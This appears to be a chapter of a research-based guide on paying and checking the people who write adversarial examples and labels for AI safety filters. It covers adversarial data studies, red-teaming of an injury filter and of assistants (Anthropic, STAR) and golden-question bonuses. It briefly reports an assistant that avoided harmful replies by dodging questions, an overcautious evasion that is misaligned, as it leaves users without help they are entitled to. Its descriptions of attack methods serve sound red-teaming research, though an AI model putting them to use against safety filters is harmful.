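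All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Participants wrote five questions per passage and highlighted each answer in the text. Everyone received $0.75 for five questions. Those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

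For each passage, the researchers collected the questions BERT had got wrong. They then drew the same number at random from all the questions the anti-BERT group had written about that passage, and the same number from the ordinary group's questions about it. This gave three training sets of 11,330 questions each. They also tried adding each set to 23,100 older questions.

The table shows the results for RoBERTa, a model that none of the study's writers had faced. Each figure is the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer, averaged here from the published scores. Earlier researchers had built each of the three adversarial test sets by asking people to defeat a different model: BERT, RoBERTa itself and an older system called BiDAF. The 12 other test sets ranged from biomedical questions to school textbooks.

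| Training questions | Three adversarial test sets | 12 other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Questions BERT got wrong | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random questions from the anti-BERT group | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| Ordinary questions | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Older questions alone | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| Older, plus questions BERT got wrong | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Older, plus random anti-BERT questions | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Older, plus ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |

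Training RoBERTa on adversarial questions helped it answer other adversarial questions, but training it on ordinary questions gave slightly better results on most other tests. When the researchers trained BERT, it did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of the 12 other test sets. The main exception was DROP, which its creators had also built adversarially.

Keeping only the questions that BERT got wrong gave no advantage on either kind of test. Adding those questions to the older ones lowered RoBERTa's average on the 12 other sets by more than four points, whereas adding a random selection of the same writers' questions left it about the same. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to defeat a model may matter more than succeeding.

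Wrong labels may be part of the reason. Other workers checked only about 20% of the questions, and the researchers discarded a writer's work if at least a fifth of that writer's checked questions were wrong. Mistakes in the unchecked questions would have been concentrated among the questions BERT appeared to get wrong, as in the arithmetic above.

The bonus also narrowed what people wrote about. In a sample of 1,130 questions from the ordinary group, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". In a sample of the same size drawn from the questions BERT got wrong, 50 began with "when" and 159 with "who". Writers had probably noticed that BERT was good at dates and names, and asked about them less. If the medicines team paid only for successful attacks, its writers might likewise abandon topics that the filter usually handled well, and a filter trained mostly on their work would have few examples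 of those topics in its training data.

### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Wallace and colleagues suspected that a single round was too short a test. They chose ten paragraphs and asked workers to write sentences that either definitely followed from a paragraph or did not. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round for 20 rounds.

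To test the results, eight researchers wrote 1,000 sentences about the same ten paragraphs without trying to defeat any model. Fifteen workers labelled each sentence, and the team removed the 21 for which nine or fewer workers chose the intended answer.

For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary sentences was the most accurate. After that, its accuracy levelled off while the adversarial groups' models kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on sentences from the third group was right 84.4% of the time and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary sentences. People were right 93.2% of the time.

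An adversarial sentence cost about twice as much as an ordinary one because people took longer to write and check it. Wallace and colleagues argue that it was still better value, since more ordinary sentences would have added little. That holds only for a project long enough to reach the point where ordinary data stops helping. A team with money for only four rounds would have paid about twice as much per sentence and got a worse model than ordinary data would have produced.

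### Rounds, amount of data and choice of test

Updating the model during data collection accounts for only part of the gain that Wallace and colleagues found. In their study, people also wrote better training data against an unchanging model than with no model. Kaushik and colleagues used unchanging models too, so updating does not fully explain the difference between the two studies.

The amount of data per text may matter more. By the end, Wallace and colleagues had about 700 checked sentences for each paragraph, compared with just over three training questions per passage in the BERT datasets. Three questions leave easy points about a passage uncovered, but 700 sentences repeat most of the easy points many times, so a writer who has to look for something difficult adds more.

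The test Wallace and colleagues used was also closer to the training data, because it drew on the same ten paragraphs. On two outside test sets, their models from all three groups did about as well as the model they had started with. Neither study, then, found that adversarial writing generally improved performance on unfamiliar material, and Kaushik and colleagues often found that it lowered performance.

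The 20-round study had two other advantages. It had every sentence checked, and it trained on all that passed, including those the model had labelled correctly. This training set resembled the other study's random selection, which produced better results than the model's failures alone.

BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA are now mainly of historical interest, and we can learn little about current systems from their scores. The comparison is still useful to the medicines team when it decides what its filter is for. If the filter covers only questions about ten common drugs, many rounds of adversarial writing could be worthwhile. If it must handle anything a user might ask, the team should probably buy ordinary examples first and mix in adversarial ones later.

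### The time needed to find one failure

Ziegler and colleagues, at the research organisation Redwood Research, recorded how long contractors took to find one text that defeated the team's injury filter. This was a direct measure of the effort an attacker would need, which accuracy on a test set doesn't provide.

The researchers trained the filter in stages, adding contractors' handwritten attacks, then automatic paraphrases of those attacks, then attacks that contractors wrote with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the filter's score and suggested replacements. The researchers kept the total number of training examples at 166,210, so the later filters differed in the kind of data, not the amount. The last column below converts the times into the number of failures that would be found in 100 hours.

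| Filter | Contractors' method | Minutes per failure (95% interval) | Failures in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | By hand | 20 (16 to 24) | 300 |
| After adversarial training | By hand | 44 (31 to 67) | 136 |
| Before adversarial training | With the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 462 |
| After adversarial training | With the tool | 26 (24 to 29) | 231 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure. The tool saved them about as much time as the training had added, so they would find only somewhat fewer failures in 100 hours with the tool against the improved filter than in 100 hours by hand against the original.

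The improvement showed up in the search times but not in a test on random samples. For that test, the researchers collected 100,033 random story continuations, of which 2,447 described an injury. At very strict settings, which also blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations, every version of the filter missed two or three of the injuries.

As failures took longer to find, they also tended to be milder, according to one researcher who rated the severity of ten from each version of the filter without knowing which version each came from. The most severe failure against the original filter referred to a character's only remaining hand, while the most severe against the final filter implied that someone's father had died earlier. Counting these two failures as equal would understate how much the filter had improved and overstate the value of the last hours of testing.

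The times also depend on the attacker. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more explicit injuries than the contractors had, partly because they tried different approaches. The 26-minute figure therefore applies to those contractors using their usual methods, and a more skilled attacker might need much less time.

### Why further rounds may stop helping

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked how far repeated rounds could go under ideal conditions. They assumed that:

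- every item has a correct label, and some model could get all of them right
- writers can find every kind of mistake the current model makes, and supply examples in proportion to how common each one is
- there is unlimited data
- in each round, developers produce a model that is wrong on at most a share ε of the current training data.

The first model trains on ordinary data. The second trains on half ordinary data and half the first model's mistakes. The third trains on equal parts of ordinary data, the first model's mistakes and the second's. The final answer on any item is the majority vote of the three.

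The vote is wrong only if at least two models are wrong on the same item. The first model is wrong on at most a fraction ε of all items. Its mistakes make up half of the second model's training data, so the second model can be wrong on at most 2ε of those mistakes. The two therefore share mistakes on at most 2ε² of all items. By the same reasoning, the first and third share mistakes on at most 3ε². The second and third share mistakes on at most 6ε², because the second may be wrong on up to 2ε of ordinary items and the third on up to 3ε of the items the second gets wrong. The vote's error rate is therefore at most 11ε². If ε is 1%, three rounds guarantee an error rate of at most 0.11%.

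Further rounds carry no comparable guarantee. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds, there are cases in which the model still gets at least ε²/8 of the items wrong. Each new round adds a part to the mixture, so each part becomes a smaller share of the whole. With 20 equal parts and an ε of 5%, a model could get one entire part wrong and still meet the target, even if that meant losing everything it had learned from an earlier round.

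This is a worst case, and other sequences of models could do much better. The researchers simulated the process 100 times on a set of small photographs and 50 times on pairs of sentences to see how often progress stalls in practice. They used only items that a model had already labelled correctly, so perfect accuracy was possible. On average, the error rate still stopped falling before it reached zero, and runs that started badly tended to stay bad.

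They also propose repeating the three-round process three times and combining the results. The guaranteed error is then proportional to ε³ instead of ε², but the design takes nine rounds of writing and is harder to organise.

Disputed labels make the outlook worse. Suppose 5% of the medicines team's conversations are so ambiguous that their labels are effectively random, and the filter is right on all the others. Its only apparent mistakes will be on about half of the ambiguous conversations. If the team builds its next training set from half ordinary conversations and half mistakes, more than 52% of the set will be ambiguous. Another round would raise this to 68%. The team would be paying writers to find ambiguous conversations, then training its filter on arbitrary labels for them. Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which a substantial share of the data ends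 up concentrated on items that no model can learn.

Wallace and colleagues' continued gains over 20 rounds are consistent with the theory, which describes a possible outcome, not a certain one. They had removed most disputed items and stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy had begun to level off.

### Human and machine attackers

Language models can now write the attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared people with Llama 3.3, an openly available model, as attackers of a classifier that labels personal stories as true or invented. Each attacker had up to ten attempts to rewrite a story so that the classifier changed its label, and saw the classifier's confidence after each attempt. The rewrite had to keep the story's meaning and roughly its length.

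| | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| True stories that the classifier then labelled invented | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Invented stories that the classifier then labelled true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Average attempts needed for the largest effect | 4.45 | 3.04 |

Llama's rewrites made stories look more truthful to the classifier, even when it was supposed to make them look less truthful. A team that relied on Llama would have quickly found one weakness and wrongly concluded that the classifier was almost immune to attacks in the other direction. People were slower but succeeded about half the time in both directions.

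Some of Llama's success came from rewording alone. When the researchers asked it to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning deception, the classifier relabelled 35.4% of the invented ones as true. When they instructed it to deceive, the figure was 53.8% after one attempt. The medicines team should run a similar control, because ordinary rewording by innocent users may defeat its filter.

To check meaning, independent raters judged how well each rewrite fitted a short summary of the original story. People's rewrites fitted less well than the originals, so the researchers removed the 70 lowest-rated of 293 human attacks and none of Llama's. By contrast, in earlier experiments by Mozes and colleagues, as summarised by Pfründer and colleagues, people's changes preserved meaning and grammar far more often than those of automated attackers, which swapped single words. When both had to preserve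 meaning and grammar, they were about equally successful, but people needed fewer attempts.

The 2026 experiment used one classifier and one machine attacker with simple instructions, so stronger models or better prompts might close the gap on true stories. It still suggests that the team should use both kinds of attacker and report missed harm and false alarms separately.

Machine-written items still need human checking. In *You Really Didn't Get That?* (2026), language models wrote questions about indirect and playful Chinese comments to diagnose misunderstandings rather than to defeat a particular model. Human reviewers examined 6,395 of these questions, found 74% usable or repairable, and removed the other 1,660.

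*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) uses adversarial design to find quiz questions on which people and AI systems have different strengths. Questions that are easy for people and hard for AI are as useful for this purpose as the reverse. For *ABench* (2026), a test of models' values, graduate students in political theory wrote the questions, a language model scored their quality, and three other graduate students reviewed samples, giving most attention to questions with low scores. A batch entered the test only if more than 90% of it passed. A threshold like this can let through a batch in which almost a tenth of the questions are flawed, unless reviewers also remove each one they reject. If a strong model then fails on 10% of the batch, flawed questions could account for nearly all of its failures.

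## Experiments on pay and checking

An annotator who labels the medicines team's conversations for a flat fee earns as much for a guess as for a careful reading. The team can change this by hiding golden questions among the items and paying a bonus for each correct answer to one. The necessary bonus depends on how much careful reading improves the answers, which may be very little on hard items.

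### When care pays

Let g be the share of items that are golden questions and b the bonus for each one an annotator gets right. Taking care raises the annotator's accuracy from a₀ to a₁ and costs c per item in time and effort. The annotator doesn't know which items are golden, so care earns an extra g·b·(a₁ − a₀) per item on average. It pays when

g · b · (a₁ − a₀) > c

In an invented case, one item in ten is golden and care costs the annotator the equivalent of 10 cents.

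| Item | Accuracy when guessing | Accuracy with care | Bonus at which care breaks even | Average bonus cost per careful label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.50 | 0.95 | $2.22 | $0.21 |
| Hard | 0.50 | 0.60 | $10.00 | $0.60 |

With a bonus of $3, an annotator who takes care earns an average of 13.5 cents more than a guesser on an easy item, but only 3 cents more on a hard one. An annotator who wanted to earn as much as possible would read the easy conversations and guess on the hard ones. A single bonus that suits most items therefore pays too little for care on the hard cases. If the team raised the bonus to $10 for every item, it would spend an average of 95 cents on each easy label it could have got for 21 cents. Much of the money for hard labels would also reward luck, because a guesser would earn 50 of the 60 cents that a careful annotator earns on each one.

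The team could instead check hard items more often. If 45% of them were golden questions, a bonus of $2.22 would be enough. But the team would need to know the answers to almost half of its hard items before hiring anyone to label them.

These figures are for annotators who are motivated only by their average earnings, know how much care would help, and cannot recognise a golden question. People who take pride in their work need a smaller bonus. Care probably also takes more effort on a hard item, which would raise the break-even bonus above $10.

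The calculation also assumes that annotators can tell hard items from easy ones before deciding how much effort to make. If they couldn't, and nine items in ten were easy, care would raise accuracy by an average of 0.415, and a bonus of $2.41 would make care financially worthwhile on every item. However, most annotators would probably notice within a few seconds that a user had not named the drug.

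### More pay, more work, sometimes better work

Mason and Watts (2009) tested the effect of pay in two experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Higher pay led people to do more work, but not better work. People who were paid more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than those paid less. Paying by quota, however, produced better work for less money than an equivalent payment per piece.

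Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that higher pay could improve quality as well. They inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article of 500 to 700 words and asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to find them. They offered everyone $0.50 and, after workers accepted, randomly assigned them to receive no bonus, an unconditional bonus of $1, or a bonus of $1 if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found.

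The conditional and unconditional bonuses each led people to find about 1.3 more mistakes on average. The conditional bonus was cheaper because only about 47% of workers earned it. It cost 36 cents per additional mistake found, compared with 77 cents for the unconditional bonus.

An unconditional bonus doesn't directly reward quality, but on Mechanical Turk a customer can reject poor work, which costs the worker the fee and damages their approval rating. Ho and colleagues suspected that workers offered a bonus tried harder because they had a larger payment to protect. To test this, they told half of the workers that finding one mistake would guarantee their base pay, and placed a mistake in the first lines of each article. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it.

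Ho and colleagues therefore write a worker's expected benefit from doing work of quality q as

p · Pr(base | q) + b · Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

where p is the base pay, c(q) is the cost of the effort, and the probabilities are what the worker believes. The first term is missing from the simple golden-question calculation. It may also explain the conflict with Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments used tasks so easy that people did well even for low pay, or gave instructions that showed workers what standard they had to meet.

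The size of the bonus mattered too. In a further experiment with 451 workers, a bonus of 5 cents had little or no effect. Across bonuses from nothing to $1, workers found 1.4 more mistakes per additional dollar, with smaller gains as the bonus grew. This helps to explain why *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin and colleagues, 2013) found that bonus size alone changed neither quality nor effort. The smallest bonus in that study was already four times the base pay, and there was no group without a bonus.

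Yin and colleagues did find an effect when the bonus changed between two tasks of the same type. People worked harder and better on the second task if its bonus was higher than the first task's, and less well if it was lower. The medicines team might therefore start with ordinary conversations at a modest bonus and raise it for hard ones. If people receive a high bonus first, a later, lower one could be less effective, even if it would have been enough at the start.

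Bonuses for finding 25% and 75% of the mistakes that others had found raised performance by about the same amount, although the result for 25% was statistically weaker. A target of 100% produced no clear gain, perhaps because some workers gave up. Workers who had to find "at least 5" mistakes found 1.9 fewer than workers with a 25% target, even though 25% of the total of 20 is also five. Workers did not know the total, so those with the 25% target may have thought they needed to find more than five.

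### Hard tasks that did not respond to bonuses

Ho and colleagues then compared four tasks, all with base pay of $0.50 and a possible bonus of $1 for good work.

| Task | Workers | Effect of the bonus | Better work from people who spent longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 spelling mistakes | 1,000 | About 1.3 more found | Yes, 0.42 more per minute |
| Judging whether 20 pairs of images are identical | 800 invited | More correct answers than under any other payment | Yes, 0.17 more per minute |
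| Copying out handwriting | 220 | No significant effect | No |
| Transcribing speech in heavy accents | 400 | No significant effect at any of three targets | No |

The handwriting was so easy that people without a bonus already copied 95.2% of the words correctly, which left little room for improvement. On the harder of two passages, accuracy was 93.5% with the bonus and 92.3% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

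The accented speech is more relevant to hard cases. People without a bonus transcribed only 75.4% of the words correctly, so they had plenty of room to improve. But bonuses for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% accuracy did not help. There was also no sign that bonuses helped with particular words. Of the 97 words, people did better with the 85% target on 52 and better without a bonus on 44. Ho and colleagues suggest that ability, rather than effort, limited their performance.

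In the golden-question calculation, this means a₁ is about the same as a₀, so no bonus is large enough to make care worthwhile. Care would likewise do little to help an annotator who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous in excess. The team should spend its money on someone who does know, or on letting annotators look the drug up.

Before offering a bonus, the team can follow Ho and colleagues' advice and run a small fixed-fee pilot to see whether people who take longer do better work. The comparison isn't conclusive, because skilled people may work faster, which could hide a real benefit from extra time. The team should also analyse easy and hard conversations separately, because if most are easy, a strong overall relationship between time and accuracy could hide the lack of one among the hard conversations.

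### Which questions can serve as golden questions

Golden questions are more difficult to choose when annotators judge which of two replies is better, because careful people can disagree. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, start from a simple model of this problem. An annotator pays full attention with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. If a careful person would prefer the first reply with probability p*, the annotator chooses it with probability

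θp* + (1 − θ)/2

The company cannot observe θ, so it estimates θ from the answers to n golden questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

Questions with a clear answer make it much easier to tell careful annotators from random clickers. If careful people choose the first reply 99% of the time, the company could ask five questions and require five correct answers. Someone who clicked at random would pass 3% of the time, and a careful annotator 95%. If careful people choose the first reply only 60% of the time, the company would need roughly 150 questions to pass 80% of careful annotators while failing 95% of random clickers.

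Adding golden questions helps less than ordinary statistics would suggest, because annotators can adjust their effort to a longer test. If their effort stayed the same, uncertainty about whether an annotator above the pass mark earns the bonus would fall exponentially with the number of questions. But a longer test is more predictable, so annotators can save effort and stay just above the pass mark. Liu and colleagues prove that, under a suitable contract with n golden questions, the variance of the result falls in proportion to 1/√(n log n), and that in the worst case no contract can do better. Going from 10 questions to 100 reduces that quantity by a factor of about 4.5.

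Liu and colleagues conclude that golden questions should have near-certain answers and should look like the other items. To find them, they use a reward model, which is trained to predict which reply people prefer, and select the pairs of replies about which it is most confident. On most of the six datasets they tested, the model agreed with the recorded preference for over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

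They then recruited 90 people on Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person chose the safer reply in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions. Everyone received the same base pay, and those who got both golden questions right received a bonus of half that amount. For 45 people, the golden questions were ordinary pairs with clear answers. The other 45 saw the same pairs with an added instruction to choose a particular reply to get the bonus.

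| Type of golden question | Accuracy on the other seven items, both golden questions right | Accuracy on the other seven items, at least one wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair with a clear answer | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The larger gap suggests that ordinary pairs better separate careful annotators from careless ones. But the two gaps differ by only about 0.3 of a correct answer per person, and the sample is small. Some people who read the replies carefully may also have failed the pairs with instructions. In one pair, the instruction was to choose a reply that explained how to hurt an ex-partner on social media, while the other reply advised against it. Someone who judged safety correctly but missed the instruction would have lost the bonus.

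Liu and colleagues suggest that their golden questions had a stronger influence on behaviour, but the experiment cannot show this because both groups could earn the same bonus, and there was no group without one. The experiment tests whether golden questions can identify good annotators, but it does not test whether the prospect of a bonus makes annotators better.

Two golden questions are also too few for a real project, because someone who clicks at random will get both right a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens, or up to a hundred, partly because annotators can learn to recognise a small set. Once they do, g is effectively zero for all other questions, and the bonus no longer rewards careful work on them.

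Choosing golden questions whose answers are certain creates a similar problem for hard cases. If every golden question is easy, and annotators can tell that an item is hard, they know nobody will check it. Even a $100 bonus would then give them no financial reason to think about it. The seven other pairs in the Prolific experiment also had relatively clear answers, so the experiment did not measure how well the method predicts accuracy on pairs with doubtful answers.

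However, an item can be hard for annotators and still have a certain answer. The leaflet's footnote about older patients settles whether a dose is too high, but most annotators miss it. Pharmacists could write golden questions like this. A reward model probably couldn't be used to find them, because it would be confident and correct only if it took the footnote into account. If even pharmacists disagree about an item, the team can't use it as a golden question.

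### Payment for agreeing with others

If nobody knows the answer, the team could give two annotators the same item and pay each a bonus when their labels match. This requires a second label but no answer key, and it lets the team check every item.

For a yes/no question, suppose that an annotator is right with probability a and the other annotator with probability r. If their errors are independent, their labels match with probability

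a·r + (1 − a)(1 − r)

Raising accuracy from a₀ to a₁ therefore increases the chance of a match by (a₁ − a₀)(2r − 1). On the easy items in the earlier example, r is 0.95 if the other person is careful, so care raises the chance by 0.405 and is worthwhile once the bonus for a match exceeds about 25 cents. On the hard items, r is only 0.60, so care raises the chance by 0.02 and the bonus would have to exceed $5. If every item had an answer key, a $1 bonus would be enough for the hard items.

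If the other person is guessing, r is 0.5 and care doesn't affect the chance of a match. Two careless annotators may therefore have no financial reason to improve. If almost every conversation is harmless, they can match every time without reading anything by agreeing to always answer "harmless".

The team can remove this last advantage by paying two annotators for how often their labels match on the same conversation, minus how often they match on different conversations. Two people who always answer "harmless" match equally often in both cases, so they earn nothing.

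This correction doesn't help with misleading items. Suppose 60% of annotators miss the footnote and label a dangerous dose as acceptable. A pharmacist who reads the footnote and answers correctly will match another annotator 40% of the time, but she would match 60% of the time if she gave the popular wrong answer. The payment would reward her for repeating a mistake she expects others to make.

Ho and colleagues' spelling bonus had a milder version of this weakness, because it counted only mistakes that other workers had also found. A team that paid for finding harmful replies in this way would not reward people for finding replies that everyone else had missed, although those finds add the most to its coverage.

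*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared social, financial and mixed incentives on Mechanical Turk. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on how well they anticipated other workers' answers. According to Ho and colleagues, four of the fourteen schemes tested were performance-based payments, and only one of those four, which penalised workers for disagreeing with others, differed significantly from no incentive.

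These results suggest that drawing attention to other people's answers can encourage care. However, the performance bonuses were only 3 cents on top of 30 cents, so the experiment was a weak test of paying for accuracy. Even if none of the fourteen schemes had any effect, there would be about an even chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% significance test. Shaw and colleagues also found that accuracy varied considerably with the difficulty of the task, so a scheme that worked on average might not work on hard items.

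Asking annotators to predict other people's answers can also reveal what a well-informed minority knows. Suppose the 40% who noticed the footnote expect 35% of annotators to say the dose is too high, while the other 60% expect only 15% to say so. The average prediction is 23%, compared with an actual share of 40%. An answer that is much more common than predicted may come from people who know something the others missed. The team could pay for such answers as well as for accurate predictions. This would work only if the people who noticed the footnote realised that others would miss it.

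The team should hide other people's labels until an annotator has answered, whatever it pays for. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, crowds that saw the consensus answer performed worse than crowds that saw no one else's answers. Seeing the most recent or most confident answers made little difference. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) describes an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which social influence also made a group's estimates on general-knowledge questions less accurate. Hiding the labels prevents direct copying, but paying for agreement still encourages people to guess what others will choose.

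### Payments to survey respondents

Survey organisations usually pay people for taking part, since they cannot mark an opinion right or wrong. The money might attract people who don't care about the survey, or make interested people treat the questions as a chore. There is little sign of either in the results from online workers. In a study of 359 Mechanical Turk workers with repeated sessions, neither the starting pay nor later increases substantially affected performance.

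*Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments using crowdsourced online samples* offers a reason why findings differ between tasks. In several experiments where customers could check whether the work was correct, pay improved workers' performance. Workers on crowdsourcing platforms know that customers check their work, and behave accordingly. A respondent who gives a thoughtless opinion faces no comparable risk, so higher pay may have little effect on the care they take.

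Very small payments for performance can make performance worse. Ho and colleagues describe an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini in which students answered 50 questions from intelligence tests. A large enough bonus for correct answers improved performance, but students with a very small bonus did worse than students with none. One disputed explanation is that the payment reduced the students' own interest in doing well. The students were paid for each correct answer, so the result doesn't show that a small thank-you payment would harm a survey.

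People who already do online tasks for money may also respond to pay differently from a hospital pharmacist who has ignored five emailed invitations. A larger fee might persuade her to take part, which would change the sample, and it might also change how carefully she works. An experiment that offers different fees in the invitation cannot separate these effects, because each fee may attract different people.

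Ho and colleagues avoided this problem in their spelling experiment by showing everyone the same offer and assigning the bonuses only after people had accepted. The number who finished did not differ significantly between the groups. The medicines team could invite everyone at the same fee and then tell a random half of those who accept that they will receive more. Any difference between the two halves in their answers to golden questions would come from the effect of the extra pay on their work. A separate comparison of invitation fees would show which people a higher fee attracts.

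### Rules of thumb and penalties

Researchers often set bonuses without much evidence. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 experiments, published up to November 2023, in which online workers made decisions with help from AI. Fifty-two mentioned a bonus, but the papers rarely explained how the researchers had chosen the amount. Only 12 discussed how incentives might have affected the results, and five discussed how they had explained the payment to participants.

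The few experiments that deliberately varied pay had mixed results. In one, rewards affected how much people over-relied on the AI, while in another the amount at stake did not affect their trust in it. The tasks and measurements differed too much to show which kind of bonus works best. Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers first decide what behaviour they want to encourage, then set fair base pay, and only then consider whether a bonus would help and how to calculate it.

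Some of the experiments also used penalties. One added 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. In the golden-question calculation, the incentive to be careful depends on the difference between the two outcomes, here 7 cents. A penalty therefore encourages care as much as a reward of the same size, and it reduces what guessers earn.

For the hard items that needed a $10 bonus, the medicines team could instead pay $5 for a correct golden answer and deduct $5 for a wrong one. A guesser would earn nothing on average, and a careful annotator would earn 10 cents per item, just enough to make up for the extra effort. The team's cost would fall from 60 cents to 10 cents per label. But with ten golden questions among 100 hard items, a careful annotator who was right 60% of the time would lose money on about one batch in six. Few people would accept these terms, and those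 who did might have good reason to complain if the reference answer later turned out to be wrong.

### Annotators who use a language model

These calculations all assume that annotators either read carefully or guess, but annotators can now also paste an item into a language model. Suppose a model is right on 95% of the easy conversations, as a careful person is, but using it takes effort worth 1 cent to the annotator instead of 10. Then no bonus, however large, would give the annotator a reason to read an easy item. If the model is no better than guessing on the hard items, a bonus of slightly more than $9 would be needed to make reading them worth the effort.

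Golden questions chosen by Liu and colleagues' method may be especially bad at detecting annotators who copy a model's answers. The method selects items that are easy for an AI model, so an annotator who copies from a similar model will probably pass. The team would then pay for human labels but receive a model's judgement. Similarly, annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions tended to adopt them.

What people are paid for can change how they use AI. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two randomised experiments, in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of the participants in each experiment had access to an AI assistant and had to use it at least once. They also randomly offered participants either a bonus for originality, which at most the top-ranked quarter of entries could earn, or a bonus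 for any work that met a standard of technical quality.

Among people with the assistant, those rewarded for originality copied less AI text word for word into their final versions than those rewarded for quality. Their writing was also more varied as a group, although this difference was statistically significant only for the camera pitches. They still used AI, and in the story experiment they spent up to 50% longer on their prompts, without a matching gain in variety. Much of the added variety in both experiments seems to have come from their own editing. Their writing was of somewhat lower technical quality, and it was still less varied than that of people who worked alone.

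The two bonuses rewarded different things and were also awarded differently. One was a competition for a limited number of prizes, while the other was open to anyone who met the standard, so the experiments can't separate the effect of rewarding originality from the effect of competition. Participants also used AI with permission, in a window that blocked switching tabs and pasting text from elsewhere, so the results are weak evidence of how often annotators use AI secretly.

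A bonus for originality could still suit people who write new attacks or training examples, because repeating a model's standard ideas would add little coverage. It would suit yes/no labelling poorly, because it could reward someone for labelling a clearly excessive dose as safe just to differ from other labellers. Jo and Raghavan cite an experiment closer to labelling, in which Holstein and colleagues substantially reduced people's over-reliance on AI in decision tasks by changing their incentives.

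The medicines team could apply this by including golden questions that current language models get wrong and pharmacists can answer confidently, such as some that depend on a footnote. An annotator who copied a model's answers would then lose the bonus on the items where human judgement was most valuable. The team would have to test these questions against each new model and replace any it could answer.

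## Observed red-teaming exercises and bounties

Organisers can't use golden questions to check a red-teamer's work, because nobody has a list of the failures the tester should find. They can still record how many people took part, how long those people worked, what they earned and what they reported, and can ask others whether each reported failure was real.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues recruited 324 people in the United States, almost all through Mechanical Turk, to make Anthropic's AI assistants behave badly. Testers were given a few example topics but otherwise chose their own attacks. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure and gave the developers pairs of replies to train on. At the end of each conversation, testers rated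 their own success from 0 to 4.

Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they earned at least $15 an hour. At those rates, the 38,961 attacks the exercise produced would have cost about $58,000 to $74,000 in wages and taken at most 3,900 hours.

The testing was less varied than one would expect from the number of people involved. About 50 workers carried out about 80% of the attacks, more than 600 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. Some workers were also much more successful than others. If a manager had recruited twice as many people, most of the additional workers would probably have contributed a few conversations and left. Paying the prolific workers to continue would have produced more attacks, but from people who had already tried hundreds of their own ideas.

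The attacks clustered around particular themes. Almost half (46%) targeted just one of the 12 model versions, because the developers needed those conversations as training data.

More attempts did allow a useful comparison between models. Assistants trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no clear trend. The system that was hardest to attack at any size generated 16 replies and showed the tester the two that a separate model rated least harmful. However, it often avoided harm by dodging questions, so a team that looked only at the attack success rate would have preferred an evasive assistant.

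### Assigned topics in STAR

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) argue in *STAR* that open-ended instructions lead testers towards weaknesses they already know or can easily exploit. Buying more attacks is expensive and doesn't guarantee better coverage, because the new testers may exploit the same weaknesses.

Their alternative, developed at Google, is to generate each tester's instructions from a template with up to five parameters:

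- the safety rule that the tester should try to make the model break
- how aggressive to be (low, medium or high)
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information
- a topic, which the tester chooses before starting
- for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, the demographic group to target.

The software picks every value except the topic at random. One tester might therefore have to ask about medicines like an ordinary user looking for facts, while another might have to try as hard as possible to get the model to break a different rule. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations this way.

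Adding a parameter doesn't have to mean more conversations, because each conversation counts towards every parameter. If the medicines team spreads 240 conversations evenly across four drug groups, three age groups and two languages, it gets 60 for each drug group, 80 for each age group and 120 for each language. Running a separate exercise for each parameter would take 720 conversations to get the same numbers.

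The saving disappears if the team wants a reliable result for every combination. Each of the 24 combinations has only ten conversations, and even if none of the ten fails, the failure rate for that combination could still be as high as 26%. *STAR* likewise notes that to compare individual combinations, the sample size has to grow with the product of the numbers of values.

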